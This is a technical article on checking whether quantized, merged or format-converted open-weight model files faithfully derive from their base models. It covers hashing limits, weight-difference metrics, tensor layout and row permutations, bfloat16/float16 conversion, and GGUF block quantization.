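# Comparing quantized, merged and format-converted model checkpoints with their full-precision base models

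## Model files, their copies and the question of tampering

A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model, which is then called "open-weight". The download is a checkpoint, a saved set of the model's weights in one or more files. The weights are stored in named arrays called tensors, most of which are two-dimensional tables with thousands of rows and columns. A mid-sized model has a few hundred tensors.

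Most people who run such models on their own machines use a copy that somebody has converted, quantized or merged, rather than the developer's files. The copy's base model is the released checkpoint it is said to derive from, which developers usually publish at full precision, meaning 16 or 32 bits per weight. The copy's weights differ from the base model's even when nobody has tampered with them, so a difference alone is weak evidence of tampering. A comparison has to establish whether legitimate conversion, quantization or merging would produce that kind of difference.

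Format conversion, the mildest of the three operations, writes the same weights into another file layout, sometimes changing the number format too. Quantization saves space by storing each weight as a small integer code, with a scale shared by a group of weights. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 15 GB at 16 bits, while a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B takes 4.4 GB. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) used that copy to test a tool for tracing a model's ancestry. Software can dequantize the copy, multiplying codes by scales to get ordinary numbers back, but the rounding error remains. Merging combines several models into one, tensor by tensor. The parent models are usually fine-tunes of the same base model, meaning versions trained further for a particular purpose.

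### Who makes the copies

Much of the conversion and quantization for home use is done with llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, and its file format, GGUF. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio build on llama.cpp. The companies that train the models do little of this work. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 code contributions to llama.cpp. Across the 69 model families with at least five contributions each, the median number of contributions from the model's own developer was zero. The project's core team and people of unknown affiliation wrote about two thirds of that code.

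The quantized files also come largely from third parties. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories (project pages with their files) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The 198 with usable files came from 61 publishers, and the publisher was usually not the model's developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that one such publisher, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models less than a year old between August 2024 and August 2025. In the paper's sample of heavily downloaded models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Merged models made up only 1.3%. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, is now the third-largest source of derivative models on the site, according to a Hugging Face report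 that Constellation Research quotes.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 models descended from a single release of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Of the release's 18 direct children, 13 were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. All the later generations came from two of the fine-tunes, so a file far down the tree carries changes made by several people.

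The number of public model repositories on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page has since passed 3.19 million. Uploaders can name a model's parent in an optional metadata field, but nobody checks what they enter.

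Most model repositories on the site don't identify a base model. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 of them in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no usable information about one. Two earlier counts agree fairly well. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base-model tag on 29.6% of 1.9 million models, and Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put the share that name a parent at under 30%. A figure of "over 60%" without documented parentage also circulates, and Bin Adil and Aamir repeat it. It comes from Horwitz and colleagues, who give it as the share of models with no documentation at all, so it understates how many lack a named parent. Some of the untagged repositories presumably hold models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, but these cannot explain much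 of the gap if, as Lan and colleagues estimate, derivatives make up 99.6% of all models.

These totals overstate the practical problem, because 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Popular repositories are better documented, but Lan and colleagues still found the information missing for 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth. They warn that where it exists it is often unreliable, since users copy metadata from one repository to another.

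### Why a hash stops helping

The standard way to check a download is with a cryptographic hash, a function such as SHA-256 that turns a file of any length into a short string. By design, it is infeasible to find two different files with the same string. If the download's hash matches the one the developer published, the download is byte-for-byte identical to the developer's file.

A hash can only establish whether two files are identical. Changing the last bit of one weight produces a hash as different from the original as if every weight had changed. Lan and colleagues point out that when a storage system hashes whole files, one altered byte prevents it from detecting anything the two versions still share. Hashing each tensor separately helps with a fine-tune that left some layers alone, since the untouched tensors still match, but not with quantization, which rewrites all of the large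 tensors.

A hash of the full-precision release, or the developer's digital signature over it, cannot be used to verify a quantized copy. The quantizer can publish a hash of the copy, which lets users check that the file they downloaded is the one the quantizer uploaded. Liu and Tsai stress that this hash does not show that the file was made faithfully from the original weights, because a dishonest quantizer could just as easily hash or sign an altered file.

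### Three questions about a copy

Once hashes are out, somebody has to compare the weights themselves, and such a comparison can address three different questions.

- Does the file descend from the claimed base model?
- Did the claimed transformation, applied faithfully, produce it?
- Does it contain a change that the transformation does not explain?

People often confuse three questions about a model file, and the answers can differ. The first is whether the file descends from the claimed base model, the second is whether the stated process produced it, and the third is whether it contains a change that the process does not explain. If somebody lightly fine-tunes a model, quantizes the result and uploads it as a plain 4-bit copy of the original, the file does descend from the claimed base model. However, the stated process did not produce it, and it contains a change that rounding does not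 explain. If an honest quantizer instead uses a slightly different software version from the one on the label, the stated process did not produce those exact bytes either, but nobody has edited the model beyond quantizing it.

Real disputes have been about different questions, including which model another descends from and how a model was produced. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis of weight statistics suggesting that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. The 2024 dispute over Reflection-70B was about production. Its makers promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but volunteers discredited that account by comparing its weights with those of other models.

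The evidence needed also differs. Descent is the easiest of the three to establish, because a model still closely resembles its parent after considerable processing. To establish faithful production, an examiner has to repeat the process and get the same file. If that fails, the examiner can only judge statistically whether the remaining difference is larger than honest error would produce, or has a different pattern.

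### Measuring a difference

Let $W$ be a tensor of the base model and $W'$ the corresponding tensor of the suspect file, dequantized if necessary. The weight difference $D = W' - W$ is meaningful only if both tensors are in the same layout and number format, since otherwise the subtraction pairs unrelated weights.

A toy tensor holds the four weights 0.031, −0.012, 0.058 and 0.004. If the quantizer can store only multiples of 0.02, its step, the gap between adjacent storable values, is 0.02. Rounding each weight to the nearest storable value gives 0.04, −0.02, 0.06 and 0, which changes the weights by +0.009, −0.008, +0.002 and −0.004.

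The relative Frobenius error, $\lVert D \rVert_F / \lVert W \rVert_F$, is the overall size of the difference as a fraction of the size of the original. The Frobenius norm $\lVert W \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the toy tensor, the relative error is 19%.

Cosine similarity treats the two tensors as vectors and measures how closely their directions match. It equals $\langle W, W' \rangle / (\lVert W \rVert_F \lVert W' \rVert_F)$, where the numerator multiplies matching weights and adds up the products. It is 1 for identical tensors and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The toy tensor scores 0.99 despite its 19% error. Cosines stay near 1 because a small relative error ε that is unrelated to the weights lowers the cosine by only about ε²/2. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between their 4-bit Mistral-7B and its 16-bit parent, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated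 model of the same shape. By this rule, 0.998 corresponds to an error of roughly 6%.

The normalized difference for a single weight is $|\Delta w| / \sigma$, the size of its change divided by the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. Dividing by σ makes changes comparable between tensors with large and small weights. In the toy tensor, σ is about 0.027, so the first weight moved by 0.34σ and the third by 0.07σ.

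The share of weights changed is the fraction of weights that differ between two files, or that differ by more than some threshold. It is very informative for two quantized files made from the same source, since most of their weights should match exactly, but nearly useless for a quantized file and its full-precision base, because rounding changes almost every weight (all four in the toy example).

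Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The singular values of $D$ are the sizes of these patterns, so they show how far the change is concentrated in a few of them. Many fine-tunes use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which restrict the change in each tensor to a small number of patterns, often about 16, whereas rounding error spreads over thousands.

The contrast can be large. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor carries independent rounding errors of typical size $e$. The Frobenius norm of the whole error is then $4096e$, but random-matrix theory puts its largest singular value at only about $128e$. Add a change that lies in a single pattern and has 5% of the norm of the rounding error. The total norm rises by about a tenth of one percent, which nobody would notice. Yet the new pattern has a size of about $205e$, well clear of the rest. (Real rounding errors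 are not fully independent, so the actual margin varies.)

### Masking and mimicry

Honest error can mislead a comparison by hiding an edit (masking) or by looking like one (mimicry).

Rounding error can mask tampering. A tensor of a million weights, centred on zero, might have a quantization step of 0.27σ, about the median Liu and Tsai found in a common 4-bit GGUF format. If rounding errors fall evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, their typical size is the step divided by √12, or 0.078σ, and the relative Frobenius error is 7.79%. Moving 1,000 of the stored weights by one full step each raises that error to 7.84%. Nobody could call 7.84% suspicious without a very exact prediction of the error in an untampered file.

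An edit made before quantization may not survive it. If somebody changes the first weight of the toy tensor from 0.031 to 0.037, it still rounds to 0.04, so the stored file is the same as before and there is no edit left to find. With a step of 0.02, an edit of 0.006 vanishes about 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it pushes the weight over a rounding boundary and the stored value changes by the full 0.02.

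Differences between honestly made files can look like tampering. Suppose two people quantize the same model, and small differences in their software give one a scale of 0.0200 for a group of weights and the other 0.0201. A weight with code 7 becomes 0.1400 in one file and 0.1407 in the other. Every weight in the group with a nonzero code differs between the files, though no one has edited anything. Liu and Tsai compared honest builds of a 1.5-billion-weight model that differed only in how the compiler had handled arithmetic. About 0.22% of the weights differed, by a median of 0.014σ. Changing a stored code by one step moves a weight roughly 20 times as far, so at least in that setting, a changed code can usually be distinguished from a build difference by its size.

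Comparison is less reliable in other settings. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, which sorts files into classes such as copy, quantized copy, fine-tune and merge, ran into both problems. Masking occurred with a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B whose weights had moved so little that its cosine with the base model was 0.9998. The two files also used different 16-bit formats, and the tool classified the fine-tune as merely a re-encoding of the base. At 4 bits and below, the tool makes the opposite error and labels a plain quantized copy of a base model as a fine-tune, with a note that it may be only a quantized copy. It still identifies the right parent in both cases.

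A looser tolerance produces fewer false alarms but misses more edits, so whoever sets it has to decide which mistake is worse. Bin Adil and Aamir chose to guard against false accusations and accepted that their tool would miss some real cases.

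## Lining up two files stored in different formats

Two files can hold the same weights under different names, in a different order or in a different encoding. The programs that load them handle these differences automatically, but anyone comparing the files has to undo the differences before subtracting one set of weights from the other. Nearly all of them can be reversed exactly.

### Names, shapes and fused matrices

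The first layer's query matrix is named `layers.0.attention.wq.weight` in Meta's original Llama files and `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` in a Hugging Face checkpoint. (Queries, keys and values are the three sets of numbers that a model's attention mechanism computes for each token, or piece of text.) In GGUF it is `blk.0.attn_q.weight`, under the naming scheme in Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification. vLLM, a program for serving models, has a *gguf loader* that translates between the Hugging Face and GGUF names with a lookup table and hand-written exceptions for particular model families. Bin Adil and Aamir map every name to a standard role, such as "attn.q", before comparing anything.

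The order of tensors within a file does not matter either, but this is easy to forget when hashing. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, rebuilt five files from Ollama's official library and at first hashed the tensors in file order, which made every rebuild appear to differ from its published file. When the comparison ignored order, all five matched.

Transposition is a bigger risk. PyTorch, the most common framework for open models, gives a matrix one row per output, while models written in Google's JAX usually have one column per output. A transposed 4,096 × 4,096 matrix still has the right shape, so a shape check won't catch the error. An examiner can test the mapping by running both versions of a known pair on the same input. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) tests a JAX-to-PyTorch converter this way on small synthetic checkpoints. The outputs agreed to within 6.3 ×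 10⁻⁷, and the test caught all seven deliberately wrong mappings. GGUF files can also look transposed when they aren't. Their headers list dimensions in the opposite order from PyTorch, so a 14,336 × 4,096 matrix appears as 4,096 × 14,336 even though the numbers are stored in the same order.

Some models fuse the query, key and value matrices into one tensor. An older llama.cpp converter, Debian's *convert_legacy_llama.py*, cuts the fused tensor of a Baichuan model into three equal blocks of rows. The same cut would be wrong for Falcon, whose original files repeat a pattern of several query heads, one key head and one value head (heads are parallel units of attention). Mixture-of-experts models, whose parallel sub-networks are called experts, often have one tensor per expert in the Hugging Face version, while in GGUF the experts are stacked in a single three-dimensional tensor.

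A few conversions change the numbers as well as their places. Google's training library MaxText (2025) rescales Llama's query weights by the square root of the head size. With heads of 128 rows that is a factor of 11.3, and an examiner who forgets it will find a cosine of 1 alongside a relative error of at least 91%. (AWQ quantization also rescales weights, for a different reason.)

### The row permutation in Llama-family files

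Llama models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, a method called rotary position embedding. Each pair comes from two rows of the weight matrix. Meta's format puts the two rows of a pair next to each other, while Hugging Face's puts the first rows of all the pairs before all the second rows. Hugging Face therefore reordered the rows when it imported Llama, as a reply in the forum thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk* explains. The GGUF converter puts them back in Meta's order.

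For example, a head might have two pairs of rows, with two weights in each row. The first members of the pairs are r₁ and r₂, and the second members are i₁ and i₂.

| Row | Hugging Face file | GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁: 0.01, 0.01 | r₁: 0.01, 0.01 |
| 2 | r₂: 0.03, −0.01 | i₁: 0.00, 0.02 |
| 3 | i₁: 0.00, 0.02 | r₂: 0.03, −0.01 |
| 4 | i₂: 0.01, −0.01 | i₂: 0.01, −0.01 |

Both files hold the same eight weights and define the same model, but comparing them row by row gives a cosine similarity of exactly 0 and a relative Frobenius error of 141%, as it would for two unrelated matrices of equal size. Other weights would give a different cosine, partly because two of the four rows stay in place. In a real head of 128 rows, only the first and last stay in place, so the cosine is about 2/128, or 0.016, if the rows are unrelated to one another.

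Moving GGUF row $2k-1$ to row $k$ and GGUF row $2k$ to row $n+k$, for each $k$ from 1 to $n$, undoes the permutation in a head of $2n$ rows. This requires the correct number of heads, which is often smaller for keys than for queries. When a model came without a configuration file, the older llama.cpp converter guessed the number by dividing the model's width by 128. If the guess was wrong, this rule does not restore the original row order, even in an otherwise faithful copy.

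The permutation affects only the query and key matrices, and it does not change their norms, standard deviations or singular values. If those statistics match but the cosine similarities for the query and key matrices are near zero, the layout is the first thing to check. Bin Adil and Aamir treat low direct similarity combined with high similarity on measures that permutation doesn't affect as an anomaly worth reporting. It can be a sign that somebody has disguised a copy, but it also appears when someone forgets to account for the permutation.

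Converters also get this step wrong. According to llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, a 2026 bug fix, the converter had been skipping the permutation for Llama-family models stored in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. This made the small model TinyLlama produce gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 4,419, compared with 43.9 after the fix and 44.0 for a 16-bit version. An affected file is broken even though nobody tampered with it, and its rows are in the other order, so an examiner should try both orders. The fix moves the scales along with the 4-bit codes, and a comparison that works on the packed data has to do the same.

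### Tied embeddings and packed codes

A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a row of numbers, and an output head, which turns the model's final numbers into a score for each token. Some models, especially small ones, have "tied" embeddings, meaning they use one matrix for both. GGUF has separate names for the two tensors, `token_embd` and `output`, and a file for a tied model may contain one copy or two. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 1,536 numbers per token, the second copy adds 230 million weights to the file without changing the model. If one file lacks an output head, the examiner should compare the other file's head with the embedding table. If the head differs from both files' embeddings by more than rounding error, the difference is real.

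Quantized tensors need unpacking too. Hugging Face's *GGUF kernels* describes a stored GGUF weight as an array of bytes with one row per output. In a 4-bit format each byte holds two codes, so the byte 167 (binary 1010 0111) contains the codes 10 and 7. In llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit type, the two codes belong to weights 16 places apart rather than to neighbouring weights. GPTQ and AWQ files usually pack eight codes into a 32-bit integer, but the two formats order the codes differently.

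After unpacking, comparing the dequantized values is safer than comparing the bytes. Liu and Tsai found a tensor whose all-zero blocks had different codes on two kinds of processor, because the processors rounded 0/0 differently. The weights were still equal, because every code stands for zero when the scale is zero.

### What a change of 16-bit format can do

Many open models are released in bfloat16, but llama.cpp's converter long produced float16 by default. A number in either format has a sign, an exponent $e$ and a mantissa $m$, and it normally stands for $\pm 1.m \times 2^e$, where $m$ is the binary digits after the point. bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, while float16 has 5 and 10. So bfloat16 covers a wider range, but float16 has finer resolution within its narrower range.

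Between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are $2^{e-7}$ apart and neighbouring float16 numbers are $2^{e-10}$ apart. A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ (0.0156) and $2^{-5}$ (0.0313), so $e = -6$.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Spacing near 0.02 | Nearest number to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 2⁻¹³ = 0.000122 | 0.0200195 |
| float16 | 10 | 2⁻¹⁶ = 0.0000153 | 0.0200043 |
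| float32 | 23 | 2⁻²⁹ = 0.0000000019 | 0.0200000 |

Every bfloat16 number in this interval is also a float16 number. For example, 0.0200195 is 164 bfloat16 spacings, or exactly 1,312 float16 spacings.

Conversion from bfloat16 to float16 is exact for every magnitude from 2⁻¹⁷ (0.0000076) up to float16's maximum of 65,504. Below 2⁻¹⁴, float16 values have a fixed spacing of 2⁻²⁴. A bfloat16 number with exponent $e$ is a multiple of $2^{e-7}$, so it still fits this spacing exactly when $e$ is at least −17. Weights smaller than 2⁻¹⁷ round to the nearest multiple of 2⁻²⁴, with an error of at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003.

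llama.cpp's *ggml : introduce bfloat16 support* gives the share of bfloat16 numbers that float16 can represent exactly as only 13%. That agrees with the calculation above, since 33 of bfloat16's 256 exponent codes lie in the exact range. But real weights are concentrated there, and 99.71% of those in Mistral 7B v0.2 convert exactly. The other 0.29% must be almost entirely weights very close to zero.

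The reverse conversion, from float16 to bfloat16, is worse. A llama.cpp developer, compilade (2024), points out in *convert-hf : support bfloat16 conversion* that it always loses three mantissa bits. Only about one weight in eight keeps its value. A weight near 0.02 can change by 0.00006, and no weight changes by more than 2⁻⁸ (0.39%) of its magnitude.

### The recast test

Suppose somebody publishes a float16 file as a plain conversion of a bfloat16 release. The examiner undoes the layout differences, converts both files to float32, which is exact, and subtracts one from the other. The difference must be zero for every base weight between 2⁻¹⁷ and 65,504 in magnitude, so the examiner needs no tolerance in that range and can detect a change in the last bit of a single float16 weight. For smaller weights, the difference can be at most 0.00000003, assuming ordinary rounding. If any of the differences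 that should be zero are not, somebody may have edited or fine-tuned the model or started from a different revision, the weights may have passed through a coarser format, or the alignment may be wrong.

To compare a float16 release with a bfloat16 copy, the examiner rounds the release to bfloat16 by the same rule (to the nearest value, with ties going to the even one) and looks for an exact match. compilade got identical files by converting directly to bfloat16 and by going through float32 first. Rounding can still erase an edit smaller than the rounding step. The exact match can also fail for numbers smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude, because llama.cpp's converter used to replace them with zero even when both formats were bfloat16, which changed the bytes but made no practical difference to the model. llama.cpp's *Fix conversion of unnormalized BF16->BF16 weights* ended that.

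This reasoning would have shown that the Llama-2-7B fine-tune that Bin Adil and Aamir's tool misclassified as a re-encoding was not one. Its cosine similarity of 0.9998 corresponds to a relative error of about 2%, whereas converting between 16-bit formats cannot produce more than 0.39%, apart from a negligible contribution from weights near zero.

Even without the base model, a float16 file converted from bfloat16 can contain evidence of later edits. Each converted weight ends in three zero bits if its magnitude is above 2⁻¹⁴. In a model trained in float16, only about one weight in eight would end that way by chance. If nearly every weight in a file ends in three zeros but a few hundred in one tensor do not, those weights probably changed after the conversion. This check would miss edits made in bfloat16 before the conversion, so it supplements a comparison with the base model but cannot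 replace it.

Part of a quantized GGUF file can also be compared exactly. llama.cpp's converter stores one-dimensional tensors, mainly the vectors used to normalize each layer's input, as float32 even when it stores the other tensors in a different format. A Llama-style model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has 65 such vectors, totaling 266,240 weights. In a plain 4-bit copy, they should equal the base model's exactly. A mismatch is strong evidence that the copy came from a different model, but many fine-tunes don't change these vectors, so a match is only weak evidence that it came from the base model.

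In any such comparison, examiners should read the number format from the tensors rather than the configuration file, because the two can disagree. compilade gives the example of rocket-3B, whose configuration file lists bfloat16 although its tensors are float16. Examiners should also do the arithmetic in float32 or wider. *BrainSurgery* (2026), which presents a tool for rewriting checkpoints, found that float16 arithmetic lost information, while float32 restored every tensor exactly.

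### Releases that are already low-precision

The recast test assumes a 16-bit original, but some developers now release their models in fewer bits. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists several such models. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models (August 2025) store their experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. MiniMax-M2 (October 2025) uses FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) mixes 4-bit and 8-bit weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) stores its experts as 4-bit integers (INT4).

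A "full-precision" copy of such a model is itself a conversion and contains no more information than the smaller file. People make these copies for practical reasons, and *AdNanny* (2026) describes converting DeepSeek's FP8 release to bfloat16 for further training. The developer may have a more precise version internally, but outsiders cannot measure what rounding changed in the release, so they have to treat the low-precision file as the base model.

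The scales determine whether the larger copy is exact. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 weights a shared scale that is a power of two, and each weight's 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign. Multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent, so bfloat16 can hold the result exactly. An unaltered bfloat16 copy therefore has at most 15 distinct values in each block, a pattern that fine-tuning would break. GGUF has an MXFP4 type too, so a converter can carry the codes over with no new rounding.

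FP8 releases usually have scales that are not powers of two. In DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases, each 128 × 128 block of weights shares a 32-bit scale, and the product of code and scale generally has too many digits for bfloat16. Rounding the product to fit changes the weight by up to 0.39%. Neighbouring FP8 values are mostly at least 6% apart, so this error is too small to make one code look like another. An examiner who repeats the multiplication with the original codes and scales should get the same bfloat16 numbers if the rounding steps are the same.

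Developers sometimes release a model in two formats. Mistral AI published Ministral 3 8B Instruct in FP8 and bfloat16 on the same day, and a third party could have quantized either. Rounding to FP8's usual three mantissa bits produces a relative error of 2–3%, so the examiner should compare the suspect file with both releases before treating the extra error as suspicious. The examiner is unlikely to be able to tell from benchmark scores which release was quantized. In the energy study, switching from bfloat16 to the developer's own FP8 version changed the score by a median of −0.15 points across 28 matched pairs.

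The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) notes that ternary models, whose weights take only three values, are distributed in ordinary floating-point files so that standard software can load them. Counting the distinct values in a tensor shows its real precision, regardless of its labeled data type.

### The parts that are not weights

Two checkpoints with identical weights can still behave differently, because the data stored with the weights determines what text reaches the model and how the model does its calculations. A GGUF file keeps all of this data in its header, while a Hugging Face release spreads it over several files.

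| Part | Usual place in a Hugging Face release | GGUF field |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and merge rules | `tokenizer.json` | `tokenizer.ggml.tokens`, `tokenizer.ggml.merges` |
| Pre-tokenizer type | `tokenizer.json` | `tokenizer.ggml.pre` |
| Special tokens, such as end of text | `tokenizer_config.json` | `tokenizer.ggml.eos_token_id` and similar |
| Chat template | `tokenizer_config.json` or a separate file | `tokenizer.chat_template` |
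| Model settings, such as the rotary base frequency | `config.json` | `llama.rope.freq_base` and similar |
| Stated origin | model card | `general.base_model.*`, `general.quantized_by` |

Even a comparison of weights alone has to include the tokenizers, because row 500 of the embedding table belongs to token 500. If the files' token numbering differs, their embedding rows are in different orders too.

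The pre-tokenizer is the rule that first cuts text into word-like pieces. Since 2024, llama.cpp has identified which rule a model uses and written its name into the file's header. Files converted before then lack this field and fall back on a generic rule. In August 2026, Patodiya found that 26 of 305 files examined in Ollama's official library still lacked the field. For one group of these, the small DeepSeek Coder models, 6 to 8% of the tokens in the test prompts came out differently, mostly in indentation and spacing. The effect on quality is less clear, because that group scored badly even at 16 bits, while the other 14 files without the field worked.

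NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains that the chat template is a short program that formats a conversation before it reaches the model. Formats differ between models, and a missing template can ruin a model's answers even when its weights are correct. Templates are plain text, so a text diff is enough to compare them, and any change to the logic is worth checking. The model settings matter just as much, because a wrong rotary base frequency changes attention in every layer that uses it, even when the weights are unchanged.

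Differences in the remaining metadata are much weaker evidence. When Liu and Tsai converted one model with a newer version of llama.cpp's converter, they got the same tensor data as the published 16-bit file but different metadata. The llama.cpp quantizer also records the local path of the importance matrix, a file of calibration statistics, so two people who quantize the same model in the same way can produce different metadata.

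## GGUF block quantization and the error it leaves

An examiner can exactly reverse a change in layout, but not the rounding of weights to a few bits. The size and pattern of the rounding error depend on how ggml, the numerical library inside llama.cpp, chooses the values a weight can take.

### Q8_0: one scale per block

Q8_0 is the simplest format in common use. ggml splits each row of a tensor into blocks of 32 weights and divides the largest magnitude in each block by 127 to get the block's scale, which is also its quantization step. It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer to get the weight's code. For each block, the file stores 32 one-byte codes and the scale as a float16, which comes to 8.5 bits per weight.

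If the largest weight in a block is 0.0635, the scale, or step size, is 0.0005. A weight of 0.0312 is 62.4 steps, so it gets code 62, which decodes to 0.0310. A weight can move by up to about 0.56 of a step, slightly more than half, because ggml computes the codes before it rounds the scale to float16. According to llama.cpp's *quantize.cpp*, Q8_0 raises the perplexity of Llama-3-8B by only 0.0026.

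### The k-quants

A 4-bit format has only 16 codes, so the placement of the storable values matters more than with 8 bits. Q8_0 places them symmetrically around zero, which wastes some of them when a block's weights run from, say, −0.030 to 0.045. The k-quants, a family of formats that ggml's pull request #1684 introduced in 2023, use several methods to avoid this waste. Of the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined, 154 had a k-quant or a related i-quant as their representative file.

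Q4_K is the 4-bit member of the family. It divides each row into superblocks of 256 weights and each superblock into eight sub-blocks of 32. A sub-block has a scale $d$ and a minimum $m$, and a weight $x$ with code $q$ (0 to 15) comes back as $dq - m$. ggml chooses these numbers in five steps:

1. It makes a first guess for each sub-block by spreading the 16 values evenly from the smallest weight to the largest, so the step is the range divided by 15.
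2. It tries 21 other spacings, in which the range covers between 14 and 16 steps. For each one it rounds the weights to codes, then finds the scale and minimum that fit those codes best. It keeps the combination with the lowest weighted squared error, $\sum_i w_i (d q_i - m - x_i)^2$.
3. It rounds the eight scales and eight minimums to 6-bit integers from 0 to 63. These are multiples of two float16 numbers that the whole superblock shares, one for the scales and one for the minimums.
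4. It goes back to the original weights and gives each one the code nearest to it under the rounded scale and minimum.
5. It packs two codes into each byte, one from a sub-block and one from the same position in the next.

In step 2, $w_i$ is $|x_i|$ plus the root-mean-square of the sub-block's weights, so errors on large weights count more in the fit. An error on a weight three times the root-mean-square counts four times as much as the same error on a weight of zero.

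A Q4_K superblock uses 1,024 bits for codes, 96 for the sub-block scales and minimums, and 32 for the two shared numbers. The total is 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits each. Q5_K works the same way, but each weight's code can take 32 values. Q6_K has sixteen sub-blocks of 16 weights, each with an 8-bit scale and no minimum, and uses about 6.56 bits per weight.

### One block by hand

This example uses eight weights, whereas a real sub-block has 32. The weights run from −0.030 to 0.045, a range of 0.075, so the first guess for the step is 0.075 / 15 = 0.005. That step gives the codes in the second column of the table, with squared errors that add up to 18 × 10⁻⁶.

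Suppose for simplicity that all eight weights count equally in the search. The best alternative spreads the range over about 14 steps instead of 15. Three codes change, the fitted scale is 0.00521, the fitted minimum is 0.0289, and the squared errors add up to 11.6 × 10⁻⁶, about a third less. (ggml's own weighting leads to the same codes here.)

The format then stores the block's scale and minimum as 6-bit multiples of two numbers shared across the superblock. If the largest scale in the superblock is 0.0063, the shared number for scales is 0.0063/63 = 0.0001, and the block's scale of 0.00521 rounds to 52 × 0.0001 = 0.0052. If the largest minimum is 0.0378, the shared number for minimums is 0.0378/63 = 0.0006, and the block's minimum of 0.0289 rounds to 48 × 0.0006 = 0.0288. The last weight, 0.045, is then (0.045 + 0.0288)/0.0052 = 14.2 steps above the bottom of the range, so its code is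 14, which decodes to 14 × 0.0052 − 0.0288 = 0.0440.

| Weight | First-guess code | Final code | Dequantized weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.030 | 0 | 0 | −0.0288 | +0.0012 |
| −0.017 | 3 | 2 | −0.0184 | −0.0014 |
| −0.008 | 4 | 4 | −0.0080 | 0 |
| −0.003 | 5 | 5 | −0.0028 | +0.0002 |
| 0.004 | 7 | 6 | 0.0024 | −0.0016 |
| 0.011 | 8 | 8 | 0.0128 | +0.0018 |
| 0.022 | 10 | 10 | 0.0232 | +0.0012 |
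| 0.045 | 15 | 14 | 0.0440 | −0.0010 |

Step 4 of the algorithm lets an examiner with the full-precision source check a Q4_K tensor weight by weight, using only the scales stored in the file. Because ggml picks the nearest code after fixing the scales, every dequantized weight in an unaltered tensor lies within half a step (here 0.0026) of the original, except when the original falls outside the range of the 16 storable values or, occasionally, when different software rounds a near-tie the other way. If someone has since moved a code by one step, the dequantized weight is normally more than half a step from the original. This check is much stricter than measuring the overall error, but it does not establish that the scales are the ones ggml would have chosen.

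### The importance matrix

Rounding errors matter more in weights that multiply larger inputs (activations). Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of weights multiplied by activations, so an error $\delta_i$ in a weight changes the output by $\delta_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the activation. If the errors are independent, the expected squared change in the output is $\sum_i \delta_i^2 \, \overline{a_i^2}$. An error of the same size therefore adds a hundred times as much to this sum in a column whose activations are usually ten times larger.

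llama.cpp can estimate the $\overline{a_i^2}$ by running the model over calibration data, which is ordinary sample text. The result is the importance matrix, or imatrix. Despite its name, it is a collection of lists, with one number for each input column of each tensor. As the imatrix documentation for llama.cpp explains, the numbers come from squared activations, and the program skips the output head by default because an imatrix usually doesn't help there.

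When quantizing to Q4_K with an imatrix, ggml replaces the weighting in the scale search with $w_i = s_i \sqrt{2\,\overline{x^2} + x_i^2}$, where $s_i$ is the column's importance and $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean squared weight in the superblock. It also tries 37 spacings instead of 21, and searches for the superblock's shared numbers instead of taking them from the largest scale and minimum. The file format stays the same. If one column in a sub-block is far more important than the other 31, the search picks a scale and minimum that put a storable value close to that column's weight, and the other 31 weights are rounded to whichever values that scale and minimum allow.

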